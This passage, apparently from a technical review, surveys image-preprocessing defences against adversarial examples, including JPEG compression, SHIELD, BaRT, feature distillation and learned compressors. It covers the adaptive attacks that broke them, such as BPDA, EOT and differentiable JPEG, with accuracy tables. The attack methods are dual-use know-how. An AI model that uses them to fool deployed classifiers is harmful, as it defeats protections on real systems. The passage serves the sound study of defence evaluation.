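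JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels did poorly against attacks on the retrained networks. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that randomness is crucial, since cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting all involve random choices, unlike the two weak methods. But the methods also differ in how much they alter the image, and JPEG at quality 75 alters it only mildly. A fairer test of randomness would compare fixed and random versions of the same transformation at equal strength.

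### SHIELD and a direct comparison

In February 2018, Das and colleagues presented SHIELD, which randomises JPEG compression. It compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. The randomness is meant to make the transformation harder for an attacker to predict, while the blocks compressed at high quality preserve some of the image's detail.

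The researchers also compared plain JPEG with total variation denoising and with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a 50-layer residual network. The table gives accuracies for selected settings, with ε = 4 for both versions of FGSM. For total variation, a lower weight means stronger smoothing.

| Transformation | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
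|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 18.40% | 7.49% | 9.78% | 10.29% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95% | 44.00% | 52.52% | 74.41% | 74.37% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32% | 50.53% | 61.47% | 71.91% | 71.86% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.08% | 53.51% | 62.52% | 69.67% | 69.63% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 55.81% | 62.43% | 67.34% | 67.32% |
| Total variation, weight 40 | 73.31% | 47.07% | 59.60% | 72.91% | 72.90% |
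| Total variation, weight 10 | 69.14% | 53.56% | 62.40% | 68.74% | 68.69% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 71.05% | 51.06% | 60.09% | 70.42% | 70.44% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 59.29% | 65.63% | 71.88% | 71.85% |

In most rows, the attacker knew the weights of the network in use but not the transformation. SHIELD faced a weaker attacker, because the perturbations were computed on the original network and SHIELD used retrained ones. Its lead over plain JPEG under FGSM may therefore come partly from the change of weights.

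The paper's headline figure, that the defence eliminates up to 98% of attacks, is the share of lost accuracy that the defence restored. DeepFool lowered accuracy by 65.81 percentage points, and JPEG compression at quality 100 restored 64.63 of them. The equivalent figure for SHIELD is 94%.

JPEG and total variation denoising gave nearly the same accuracy when their settings were matched. JPEG at quality 30 reached 70.08% on clean images and 62.52% under iterative FGSM, while total variation at weight 10 reached 69.14% and 62.40%. Under FGSM, the two were within a tenth of a percentage point. JPEG was much faster, taking at most 107 seconds to process the 50,000 images on a desktop computer, or about two milliseconds each. It ran at least 22 times faster than total variation denoising and 14 times faster than the median filter. The comparison did not include random pixel dropping, which Guo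 and colleagues combined with total variation minimisation.

The results in the table also match Kurakin's finding about one-step attacks. Iterative FGSM does more damage than FGSM when there is no defence, but less when any of these transformations is applied. An attack's success against an undefended network is therefore a poor predictor of how well its perturbations work after the image is transformed.

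Retraining on compressed images raised accuracy by more than 7 points under the strongest FGSM attacks. Larger ensembles added little. With eight retrained networks and 64 votes, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4 was 60.13%, compared with 59.29% for SHIELD's four votes. One reason may be that the networks resembled one another. Cornelius and colleagues, who included several of SHIELD's designers, later found that the weights of its four networks had an average cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.42 for four networks trained from scratch. They also found that SHIELD failed on almost every image once the attacker knew the whole defence.

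Das and colleagues entered a simpler version of the defence in a 2017 competition, where other people chose the attacks. Their ensemble used JPEG at qualities 90, 80 and 70, without retraining or random blocks, and came 16th out of more than 100 entries.

### Why almost any change undoes a minimal perturbation

The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool results are little help in working out which frequencies JPEG removes, although they look like the best evidence for it as a defence. With every transformation in the table, accuracy under these two attacks is within 0.7 points of accuracy on clean images given the same transformation. The attacks therefore have almost no effect once the image is transformed, and the only remaining loss comes from the damage the transformation does to ordinary images. JPEG at quality 100 has the highest accuracy because it changes the image least.

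The perturbations were extremely small. Relative to the image, Carlini–Wagner perturbations were about one twenty-fourth as long as those from FGSM. FGSM at ε = 4 changes nearly every value by four grey levels, so the typical Carlini–Wagner change was about a sixth of a grey level. Ordinary JPEG software accepts only whole grey levels, so rounding the pixels before compression may have erased much of the perturbation. Guo and colleagues enlarged their Carlini–Wagner perturbations to more than twenty times this relative length, and their defences recovered far less.

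With a linear classifier, a slight reduction in size is enough to undo a minimal perturbation. DeepFool's perturbation is only 2% longer than the distance to the decision boundary. If a transformation preserves the image and shrinks the perturbation by more than 1.96%, the image returns to the correct side, because 1.02 × 0.98 is just under 1. This is true whether the reduction comes from high or low frequencies.

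*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) tested five ways of altering adversarial images, each at many strengths: compression that discards frequencies, a reduction in colour levels, compression by singular value decomposition, and two kinds of random noise. The images came from PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks tuned to stay as close as possible to the original, by an attacker who did not know of any defence. At its best strength, each method restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 93.56% and 76.13%. These best results came at nearly the same amount of distortion, which suggests that the amount of change to the image mattered more than the kind.

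Random noise recovered about nine tenths of the correct labels. If the boundary were flat near these images, noise should recover at most half, because it would be about as likely to push an image further into the wrong region as back out of it. The higher rate suggests that the boundary curves and that these attacks end in narrow pockets of the wrong label, surrounded mostly by the right one. Consistent with this, Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the network's output changes more steeply around such images than around natural ones.

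This does not contradict the shuffling experiment of Dziugaite and colleagues, in which noise made matters worse. They used FGSM with a fixed step of one grey level, which usually carries an image well past the decision boundary. Noise can't reliably bring it back, but JPEG often did, so the arrangement of JPEG's changes must have helped. Their result is better evidence for a special effect of JPEG than the much higher recovery rates against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but it does not identify the cause, which could be the loss of fine detail or the return to the grid of JPEG images.

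Cleaning helps less as the attacker pushes the image further past the decision boundary. The defender has to change the image more to overcome the perturbation, and eventually that change is large enough to cause errors by itself. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that an attacker can reach this point with an imperceptible perturbation, without knowing which transformation the defender uses.

### The cost in clean accuracy

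Larger perturbations need stronger cleaning, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the SHIELD comparison, lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 20 raised accuracy under iterative FGSM by 9.91 points and reduced accuracy on clean images by 7.23 points. The lower quality setting therefore reduces total errors only when more than about 42% of the images come from this attack. A defender may still prefer it when attacks are rarer if errors under attack do more harm.

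In *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy nine ImageNet networks lost to JPEG compression without any attack. The networks lost 2.9 to 5.4 points at quality 20 and 6.7 to 14.2 points at quality 10. The researchers then retrained each network on images compressed at random qualities from 10 to 90. Four of the nine networks are shown here.

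| Network | No compression | Quality 20 | Quality 20, retrained | Quality 10 | Quality 10, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.31% | 71.20% | 75.46% | 63.43% | 73.18% |
| VGG-19 | 73.44% | 68.08% | 72.66% | 59.27% | 69.50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.72% | 65.55% | 69.21% | 57.23% | 65.65% |
| EfficientNet B3 | 83.98% | 81.11% | 81.84% | 77.24% | 79.78% |

After retraining, ResNet-50 still lost accuracy to compression, scoring about 1 point below its own best result at quality 20 and 3 points below at quality 10. The loss at quality 20 seems to disappear if the retrained network is compared with the original network on uncompressed images. But some of the improvement probably came from the extra training alone, because the retrained network reached 76.55% at quality 90, more than the original scored without compression. EfficientNet B3 gained the least from retraining, and at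 quality 90 it scored lower with retraining (82.83%) than without it (83.75%).

A defence would probably reduce accuracy more than these figures suggest. Ehrlich and colleagues compressed the original photographs before shrinking and cropping them, which hides some of the distortion. Das's group and Guo's group transformed the smaller image that the network receives. In that setting, compression at quality 20 lowered the accuracy of the SHIELD group's 50-layer network by 7.87 points before retraining, nearly twice the loss that Ehrlich and colleagues found for ResNet-50.

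A more accurate network can lose more accuracy to compression than a less accurate one. When Ehrlich and colleagues compressed images at quality 10 without retraining the networks, VGG-19's accuracy fell by 14.2 points, from 73.44% to 59.27%, while ResNet-18's fell by 11.2 points, from 68.84% to 57.62%.

Even after retraining, total variation minimisation in the form that Guo and colleagues used lowered accuracy on clean images. Their network scored 66.29%, about 10 points below the ordinary ResNet-50, while quilting lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Retraining makes the second premise more nearly true, but the network still can't learn from details that the random dropping of pixels has erased or that smoothing has flattened.

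## Attackers who know of the transformation

Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and image quilting to resist an attacker who knew about them, for two reasons. Both methods are hard to differentiate, so the attacker cannot easily work out which change to the image would raise the classifier's loss. Both also make random choices, so a perturbation must work on the range of images the defence might produce, which is harder than making it work on one. Guo and colleagues judged a median filter to be a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

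They did not test this argument themselves, but other researchers soon did, starting with JPEG.

### A smooth substitute for rounding

Most of JPEG poses no difficulty for a gradient attack, since the colour conversion, the averaging of colour values and the DCT are all weighted sums, which have simple slopes. The rounding is an obstacle because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels contains this slope as a factor, so it is zero too and gives the attack no direction in which to change the pixels.

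In December 2017, Shin and Song replaced the rounding with

r(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

This function differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, but its slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero only at whole numbers. The slope is 0.12 at x = 0.2 and approaches 0.75 at x = 0.5. The gradient is therefore largest for the coefficients closest to rounding to a different number, where a small change has the most effect.

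They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the substitute to compute the perturbations and a real JPEG encoder to test them. The table shows accuracy under iterative FGSM with a budget of one grey level. In the last row, the attacker combined gradients from four versions of the system, one without JPEG and one for each of the three quality settings.

| Perturbation computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
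|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| The network without JPEG | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| All four versions | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

JPEG compression at quality 25 kept accuracy at 52.0% against an attacker who ignored the compression, only 8 points below its level on clean images. Accuracy fell to 12.9% when the attacker knew the quality setting.

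Perturbations computed for quality 25 did little harm at other qualities, or even to the network with no JPEG in front of it. This can happen because the rounding thresholds depend on the quality. For example, a coefficient with a step of 24 in the standard table has a step of 48 at quality 25 and 12 at quality 75. If its value is 23 in the clean image and the attacker raises it to 25, the decoded value jumps from 0 to 48 at quality 25 but stays at 24 at qualities 50 and 75. Without JPEG, the value changes by only 2. An attacker who knows the quality can therefore use the rounding to amplify a small change, but only at that quality.

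Combining the four gradients largely solves this problem for the attacker. Shin and Song gave more weight to the versions that the perturbation had so far fooled least. The combined attack was weaker at quality 25 than the specialised one, but it lowered accuracy at every setting tested. With a budget of three grey levels, accuracy fell to 1.0% without JPEG and 10.6% at quality 25. They tested only the qualities that the attacker had included, so the results do not cover the settings in between.

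The difference is clearer in targeted attacks. With a budget of seven grey levels, an attack that ignored JPEG produced the attacker's chosen label on 0.1% of images compressed at quality 25. The combined attack succeeded on 69.1% and the attack specialised for that quality on 64.5%, although the combined attack's perturbations were slightly longer.

The results also reverse a pattern from the earlier experiments, in which one-step FGSM perturbations survived cleaning better than iterative ones. At quality 25 and one grey level, accuracy was 51.6% under FGSM and 52.0% under the iterative attack when the attacker ignored JPEG. When the attacker took JPEG into account, accuracy fell to 22.5% under FGSM and 12.9% under the iterative attack. The iterative perturbations had been fragile because they were computed without accounting for compression.

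### Passing the gradient straight through

Shin and Song's method requires the attacker to rebuild JPEG from differentiable parts. Doing the same for image quilting would be laborious. In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues described a much simpler approach, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Computing a gradient takes two passes through the system. The forward pass turns the image into an output, and the backward pass works out how each pixel affected that output. BPDA runs the real transformation g in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces g with a differentiable function that behaves similarly. For a cleaning method, the simplest choice is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then computes

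∇ₓ J(g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z J(z, y) at z = g(x).

The attacker cleans the image, finds the change that would most harm the classifier on the cleaned image, and applies that change to the uncleaned one.

The substitution works because g(x) ≈ x, a property that a defender cannot easily avoid. A cleaning method has to return a picture close to the original, or the classifier will no longer recognise it. If the output stays close to the input everywhere, a large enough change in the input must produce a similar change in the output. Rounding, for example, has a slope of zero at almost every point, but its output rises by one step for each step of input, so its average slope is 1, the same as that of the identity.

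At JPEG quality 75, the quantisation step for the finest brightness pattern is 50. Suppose an image's coefficient for this pattern is 10, the classifier's loss would rise if the decoded coefficient were larger, and the attack adds 4 to the coefficient in each round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient before JPEG | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Coefficient after JPEG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

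For three rounds, the image that the classifier receives does not change. An attack that used the true slope would never have started, because that slope is zero. BPDA keeps changing the pixels in the same direction, and in the fourth round the coefficient passes the threshold of 25 and its decoded value jumps to 50. The attacker has changed each pixel by less than 4 grey levels, but some pixels in the decoded block have changed by about 12. If the jump is too large, the gradient at the new image points the other way and the attack steps back.

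Total variation minimisation can be treated in the same way, although its output responds differently. In the earlier row of four pixels at 0 and four at 10, raising one of the two middle pixels of the first plateau by 1 raises the whole plateau by a quarter of a level in the output. Under the identity approximation, only that pixel would change, and it would rise by 1. The approximation is wrong for this single-pixel change but correct when all four pixels rise by 1, because the output plateau then also rises by 1. An attack based on the identity therefore wastes some of its perturbation budget on fine patterns that the smoothing flattens, but the broad part of each step has the intended effect.

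BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is inexact. Athalye and colleagues also found it important to replace g only in the backward pass. If g were replaced with the identity function in both passes, the attack would amount to attacking the network without the transformation, as an unaware attacker does.

BPDA can also be used against defences other than JPEG compression and smoothing. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8 grey levels, and thought an attack through the whole system would take too much computation to be practical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 9%. They had less success with Defense-GAN, which rebuilds handwritten digits with an image generator. The attack succeeded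 on only 45% of images, because the imperfect search for a matching digit also altered images that a perfect search would have left unchanged.

### Averaging over the random choices

Randomness poses a different problem, because a perturbation computed for one set of random choices may fail on the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by raising the average loss over all possible choices. If t is a transformation drawn at random, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

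∇ₓ E[J(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ J(t(x), y)].

The attacker samples several transformations, computes the gradient for each and follows the mean. If the defence is both random and hard to differentiate, such as total variation minimisation with dropped pixels, the attacker uses BPDA to obtain each gradient and EOT to average them.

Averaging the gradient over many random draws makes its sign more reliable. Suppose that, for one pixel, the gradient is a constant 0.1 plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, and the sign is then correct 84% of the time. An attack that takes hundreds of steps gets part of this benefit even with one draw per step, because the noise tends to cancel across steps.

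Guo and colleagues were right that a perturbation that works for the whole distribution of transformed images is harder to find than one that works for a single image. But the defence must still give an ordinary photograph the same label whichever pixels it drops, so the network has to respond similarly to all the transformed versions. A perturbation that causes errors on many versions is then likely to cause errors on most of the rest.

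Athalye and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random wrong label as the target for each. They used BPDA against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, EOT against cropping, and both together against total variation minimisation and quilting. They first reproduced the original finding that the strongest defences kept accuracy above 60% when the perturbation's Euclidean norm was 1% of the image's. With their own attacks at the same size, accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the network gave every image its target label.

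The paper gives the typical change per pixel in this test as 0.005 in the results table but 0.05 in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger value must be a slip. No pixel value exceeds 1, so a perturbation whose norm is 1% of the image's cannot average more than 0.01. The table's 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels. In an earlier version of the paper, Athalye and colleagues listed 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels, with an accuracy of 1%. By either figure, a typical change of one or two grey levels per pixel was enough for the attack.

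Cihang Xie and colleagues had proposed another random transformation, which resizes the image slightly and pads it with blank pixels. They measured 32.8% accuracy against an attacker who used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed an attack on more of the possible choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of about 8 grey levels, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The original attack had overfitted to its small set of sizes and positions, just as Shin and Song's perturbations overfitted to a single JPEG quality.

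### Removing a perturbation and hiding it

A transformation removes a perturbation if its output is much the same with or without the perturbation. JPEG at quality 20 removes a checkerboard of 8 grey levels from a plain grey background, regardless of the attack method.

A defence may only hide the perturbations that would defeat it. The budget then contains a perturbation that survives the cleaning and changes the label, but the gradient does not lead to it. The attack fails only because it searches badly, and a better search defeats the defence within the same budget. Athalye and colleagues called this "obfuscated gradients" and distinguished three causes. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, as with JPEG's rounding. *Stochastic gradients* vary with the defence's random choices. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become extremely small or large over a very long computation, such as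 repeated passes through a neural network.

JPEG compression and total variation minimisation remove some fine patterns and make the harmful patterns that remain harder for an attacker to find. Removing one family of perturbations protects an image only if no other family within the perturbation budget can change its label, and both methods let smooth patterns through.

A failed attack cannot distinguish the two cases, because the label survives in both. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is hiding perturbations:

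- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative attacks, which suggests that the iterative search has got stuck.
- Attacks that don't use the defended system's gradient succeed more often than attacks that do, although knowing the gradient should only help.
- An attack with no budget limit fails on some images, although such an attacker could replace the picture altogether.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
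- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

Thermometer encoding rewrites every pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' direct attack but only 67% against perturbations computed on another network, a sign that the direct attack was too weak. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

Some early results for image cleaning resemble these signs. When Guo and colleagues attacked their retrained networks, for example, total variation minimisation did worse under FGSM than under the iterative version. But the attacker in those tests computed gradients on the network without the transformation, so the results may show only that cleaning removed some perturbations effectively. The signs are informative when the attack targets the whole system, including the transformation.

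Seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims of Mądry's group about adversarial training, which passed all five checks for obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel by up to about 8 grey levels. Guo and colleagues had considered it a weakness of adversarial training that attackers can differentiate the trained network. This turned out to be an advantage, because it let researchers measure how robust the network was.

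### Keeping the details secret

One response was to deny the attacker full knowledge. Guo's group told Athalye and colleagues privately that its defence may be stronger if the attacker does not fully know the quilting process. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) goes further and proposes concealing the whole transformation behind a secret key, so that nobody without the key can run or query it. According to the paper, even approximating the transformation would be close to impossible for an attacker.

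Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key but not a secret method, because a defender can easily replace a leaked key. JPEG's quality setting makes a poor key, since there are only a hundred settings and many give similar images. With perturbations limited to one grey level, keeping the quality secret from Shin and Song's attacker raised accuracy at quality 25 from 12.9% to 27.9%. Cornelius and colleagues argue that the choice of defence is also a poor key, because so few are known that an attacker can try them all. The label-only, low-frequency attack by Guo, Frank and Weinberger did not require this search.

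The problem also arises outside image classification. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can often guess how a system prepares its input, because the common choices are limited. It proposes encrypting each 16-byte block of a file with a secret key before the detector reads it. Identical blocks stay identical after encryption, so a detector can learn to recognise them. This would work badly for photographs, because changing one pixel by one grey level, which a classifier should ignore, would scramble the whole block.

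Secrecy about the network's weights is more useful than secrecy about the transformation, as later tests of SHIELD show.

### SHIELD's random blocks

SHIELD, the four-network defence by Das and colleagues, compresses each block of an image at a quality chosen at random from four levels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks, so SHIELD can assign the qualities in about 10⁴⁷² ways.

Cornelius and colleagues found that an attacker can ignore nearly all of the possible block patterns. Their attack used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG to compress the whole image at each of the four qualities in turn, without simulating any random pattern of blocks, and averaged the four networks' raw scores over the four versions. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16 grey levels, and targeted the label to which the system assigned the lowest probability.

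| What the attacker has | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The type of network only | 38.1% |
| The transformation, and four similar networks trained by the attacker | 21.4% |
| The transformation and one of SHIELD's networks | 20.3% |
| The whole defence | 1.7% |

With full knowledge, the attacker also got the chosen label on 643 of the 1,000 images. Training SHIELD's four networks separately from scratch, so that they had less in common, reduced this number to 489. It barely changed accuracy, which was 2.2%, so the attacker could still cause nearly every image to be misclassified.

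The defence did better in one respect in the middle rows of the table. An attacker who had to train substitute networks lowered accuracy by two thirds but never obtained the chosen label. Cornelius and colleagues consider this situation realistic, because a company can keep the network's weights on its own servers. Whether the defence is good enough depends on the use, since passing for a particular person requires a specific wrong answer, while making a car miss a stop sign requires only some wrong answer.

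The retest also revealed a mistake in the original evaluation. Cory Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images fooled his own version of SHIELD but not the published code. That code still cropped the centre of every image during testing, a step meant only for training, and the original attacks had not accounted for it. When he switched off the cropping, the images fooled the published version too. Further experiments showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness, so the published accuracy figures measure the combined effect of random compression and cropping. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, who found that cropping worked best against an attacker who did not expect it.

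### Larger sets of random transformations

SHIELD's randomness may have failed because its four settings were too similar. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried a defence called BaRT, which uses a far more varied set of transformations. They accepted that each transformation is weak by itself but hoped that a random combination of many would be strong. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the transformations, which include JPEG compression, noise, swirling, zooming, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and several kinds of denoising. For each image, the defence randomly selects which transformations to apply, their order and their strength.

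This is a better test of the argument for randomness, because the transformed images differ much more from one another. The identity function is also a poorer substitute in the backward pass. Swirling moves the contents of one pixel to another, so a gradient computed on the swirled image belongs to the wrong pixels of the original. An attacker can often avoid this problem by differentiating the transformation directly, as Athalye and colleagues did with cropping, but has to do so for every transformation used.

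Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against an attack that combined BPDA with EOT. NVIDIA, whose processors ran the experiments, reported in a blog post that accuracy on ImageNet under attack was 57.1%, which it described as 24 times better than earlier defences. This figure counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, so it is not comparable with most other accuracies here. NVIDIA also said that attackers would need a prohibitive amount of computation. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected that kind of argument, writing that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

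*Beware the Black-Box* points out that the original evaluation did not include attacks that work without the defended system's gradient, so nobody could check for the second warning sign, a gradient attack that does worse than one without gradients.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the version of BPDA used against BaRT was ineffective and had probably made the defence look more robust than it was. They then tried to build the strongest defence of this type, choosing the transformations carefully and tuning their settings by an automatic search. They showed with an improved attack that even this version was not robust on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

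Raff and colleagues overestimated their defence even though they tested it adaptively, using both of the 2018 attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined a series of published defences, concludes that subtle differences in implementation can determine whether an attack works. It also concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they include it in a principled way.

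Randomness also makes it harder to define a successful attack, because the classifier may give different answers to the same image and any single answer may be right or wrong by luck. *Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes judging such a classifier by its average output over many random draws, which is fixed for each image. Evaluations typically used only 10 to 30 draws, and the paper argues that attackers should use enough to estimate the average accurately before declaring an image adversarial. Under this rule, an attack can't succeed through one lucky draw. But the defence also loses much of its unpredictability, since anyone who knows the distribution can estimate the same average.

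Adversarial training did help Sitawarin and colleagues. Robustness rose by a large margin when they trained the network on images from their improved attack, with the random transformations in place. That gain does not show how much the transformations themselves contributed. For PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues had compared an adversarially trained network with and without the cleaning step, and found that the step added nothing.

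## Later defences that change what is discarded

JPEG chooses what to discard based on human vision, while total variation minimisation favours flat regions. Neither criterion has much to do with how a network classifies images, so the attacks of 2017 and 2018 left open whether the problem was these two methods or cleaning the input in general. Later researchers still cleaned the input but used different criteria for what to discard.

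### A quantisation table for networks

*Feature Distillation* redesigns JPEG's table of step sizes. The paper reports that the DCT of FGSM perturbations is spread almost at random over all 64 frequencies. A table that rounds fine patterns coarsely and smooth ones lightly would therefore leave much of such a perturbation in the image.

The researchers derived a quantisation step large enough to remove every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. Such a perturbation changes no DCT coefficient by more than 8ε, so a step above 16ε rounds every coefficient back to its original value, provided the clean image's coefficients are already multiples of the step. For ε = 8 grey levels, the step would have to exceed 128 at every frequency, and each block's average brightness would be stored only to about the nearest 16 levels. They instead used steps of 20 and 30. A step of 20 guarantees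 removal only of perturbations smaller than 1.25 grey levels per pixel.

To choose between the two steps, they measured how widely each coefficient varies across ordinary photographs. The 15 most variable frequencies get a step of 20 and the other 49 get 30, because they reasoned that larger coefficients contribute more to the network's output. The most variable frequencies are mostly the smooth patterns, so the table still preserves these more precisely than the rest, but the difference is far smaller than in the standard table, whose steps run from 10 to 121. The size of a coefficient is only a rough guide to what a network uses. A network could recognise some of the CIFAR-10 images described earlier from their faint high-frequency part alone.

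The one-pass version of the defence quantises only the image that the classifier receives. In the two-pass version, the camera also applies the new table when it saves the picture, so the clean image lies on the JPEG grid before anyone attacks it. Against six attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence, the one-pass version averaged 56% accuracy and the two-pass version 91%. Total variation minimisation averaged 59.8%, so the new table alone did no better on attacked images, although it preserved clean accuracy much better (68.5% against 60%). The two-pass result requires that the defender controls the camera and that the attacker alters the file after it is saved. It therefore does not extend to physical attacks such as a sticker on a road sign, which is already in the scene when the camera compresses the image.

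The paper's best-known claim is a "defense efficiency" of about 60% under BPDA, an attack that replaces the transformation's gradient with an approximation. Defense efficiency here means accuracy on 100 attacked images that the undefended network had classified correctly.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| Total variation minimisation | 68% | 0% |
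| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| New table | 77% | 10% |
| New table, steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
| New table, steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

Reaching 60% lowered clean accuracy by four points, not the loss of about one point that the abstract reports alongside it. The one-point loss came with the original table, which kept 10%. With 100 images, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

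The attack may also have been weak. It ran for 100 rounds, and the description of the test gives no perturbation budget. With steps of 60 and 90, BPDA may have to change a coefficient by a large amount before the decoded image changes. Shin and Song's earlier attack, with a budget of only one grey level, did more damage at quality 25 than BPDA did here at quality 20, although on a different network.

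*Beware the Black-Box* later tested feature distillation and found little support for it. The attacker did not know the network's weights but could query the defended system, and trained a substitute network on its outputs. On CIFAR-10, feature distillation gained 13.8 percentage points over no defence when the attacker had all the training data, but made roughly no difference or did worse when the attacker had only part of it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, it did worse than no defence throughout. The 60% figure came from ImageNet photographs, so these results do not directly refute it. But the attacker here was also weaker than one using BPDA, which uses the network's weights.

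### Compressors that learn what to keep

A learned compressor replaces JPEG's fixed formulas with two neural networks. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, which the system rounds, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from them. Training on many photographs determines what the list contains. An early defence of this kind, ComDefend, halves the bits per pixel and adds random noise to the compact version. In the same tests, *Beware the Black-Box* found that a model with ComDefend was about as vulnerable as an undefended one on CIFAR-10 and did 8.84 points better on average on Fashion-MNIST.

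Designers can train such a compressor towards two different goals. Low distortion means that the output stays close to the original image. High realism means that the outputs, taken together, are statistically like natural photographs, whether or not each one matches its original. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, write the usual training objective as

L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism,

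where the rate is the number of bits needed and λ and β set the balance.

The two goals conflict wherever the code has lost a detail. Suppose each pixel in an image of rough cloth was either 100 or 140, with equal probability, and the code no longer records which. Setting every pixel to 120 gives a squared error of 400 per pixel. Choosing 100 or 140 at random gives an average squared error of 800, because each pixel has a one in two chance of being wrong by 40. The first output is closer to the original but is a flat grey patch, while the second looks like cloth. JPEG and total variation minimisation both tend to produce the flat patch.

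Räber and colleagues expected realistic output to help a defence because it lacks the compression artefacts that confuse a network trained on ordinary photographs, and because its invented detail may cover what remains of the perturbation. They tested several compressors on ImageNet against attackers who knew the defence. The attacks included PGD with the compressor's true gradient, usually for 10 steps, and BPDA with either the identity function or a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor. For compressors with adjustable realism, they also computed gradients at other realism settings.

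The table gives a ResNet-50's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, with ε in grey levels. HiFiC builds on Hyperprior and adds training for realism. CRDR and MRIC are each a single system with a realism setting.

| Compressor | No attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
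| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% | 2.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

The comparison between Hyperprior and HiFiC is weak evidence about the effect of realism, because Hyperprior hardly lowers clean accuracy and so probably discards much less. CRDR and MRIC give a fairer test. High realism also raised CRDR's accuracy on clean images, but this does not explain all of its advantage under attack, because at ε = 8 the high-realism version kept 34% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version kept 19%. A vision transformer was more vulnerable than the ResNet-50. Its accuracy at ε = 8 fell to 13.86% with high-realism CRDR in front of it and to 0.04% with JPEG.

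### Realism or a weak attack?

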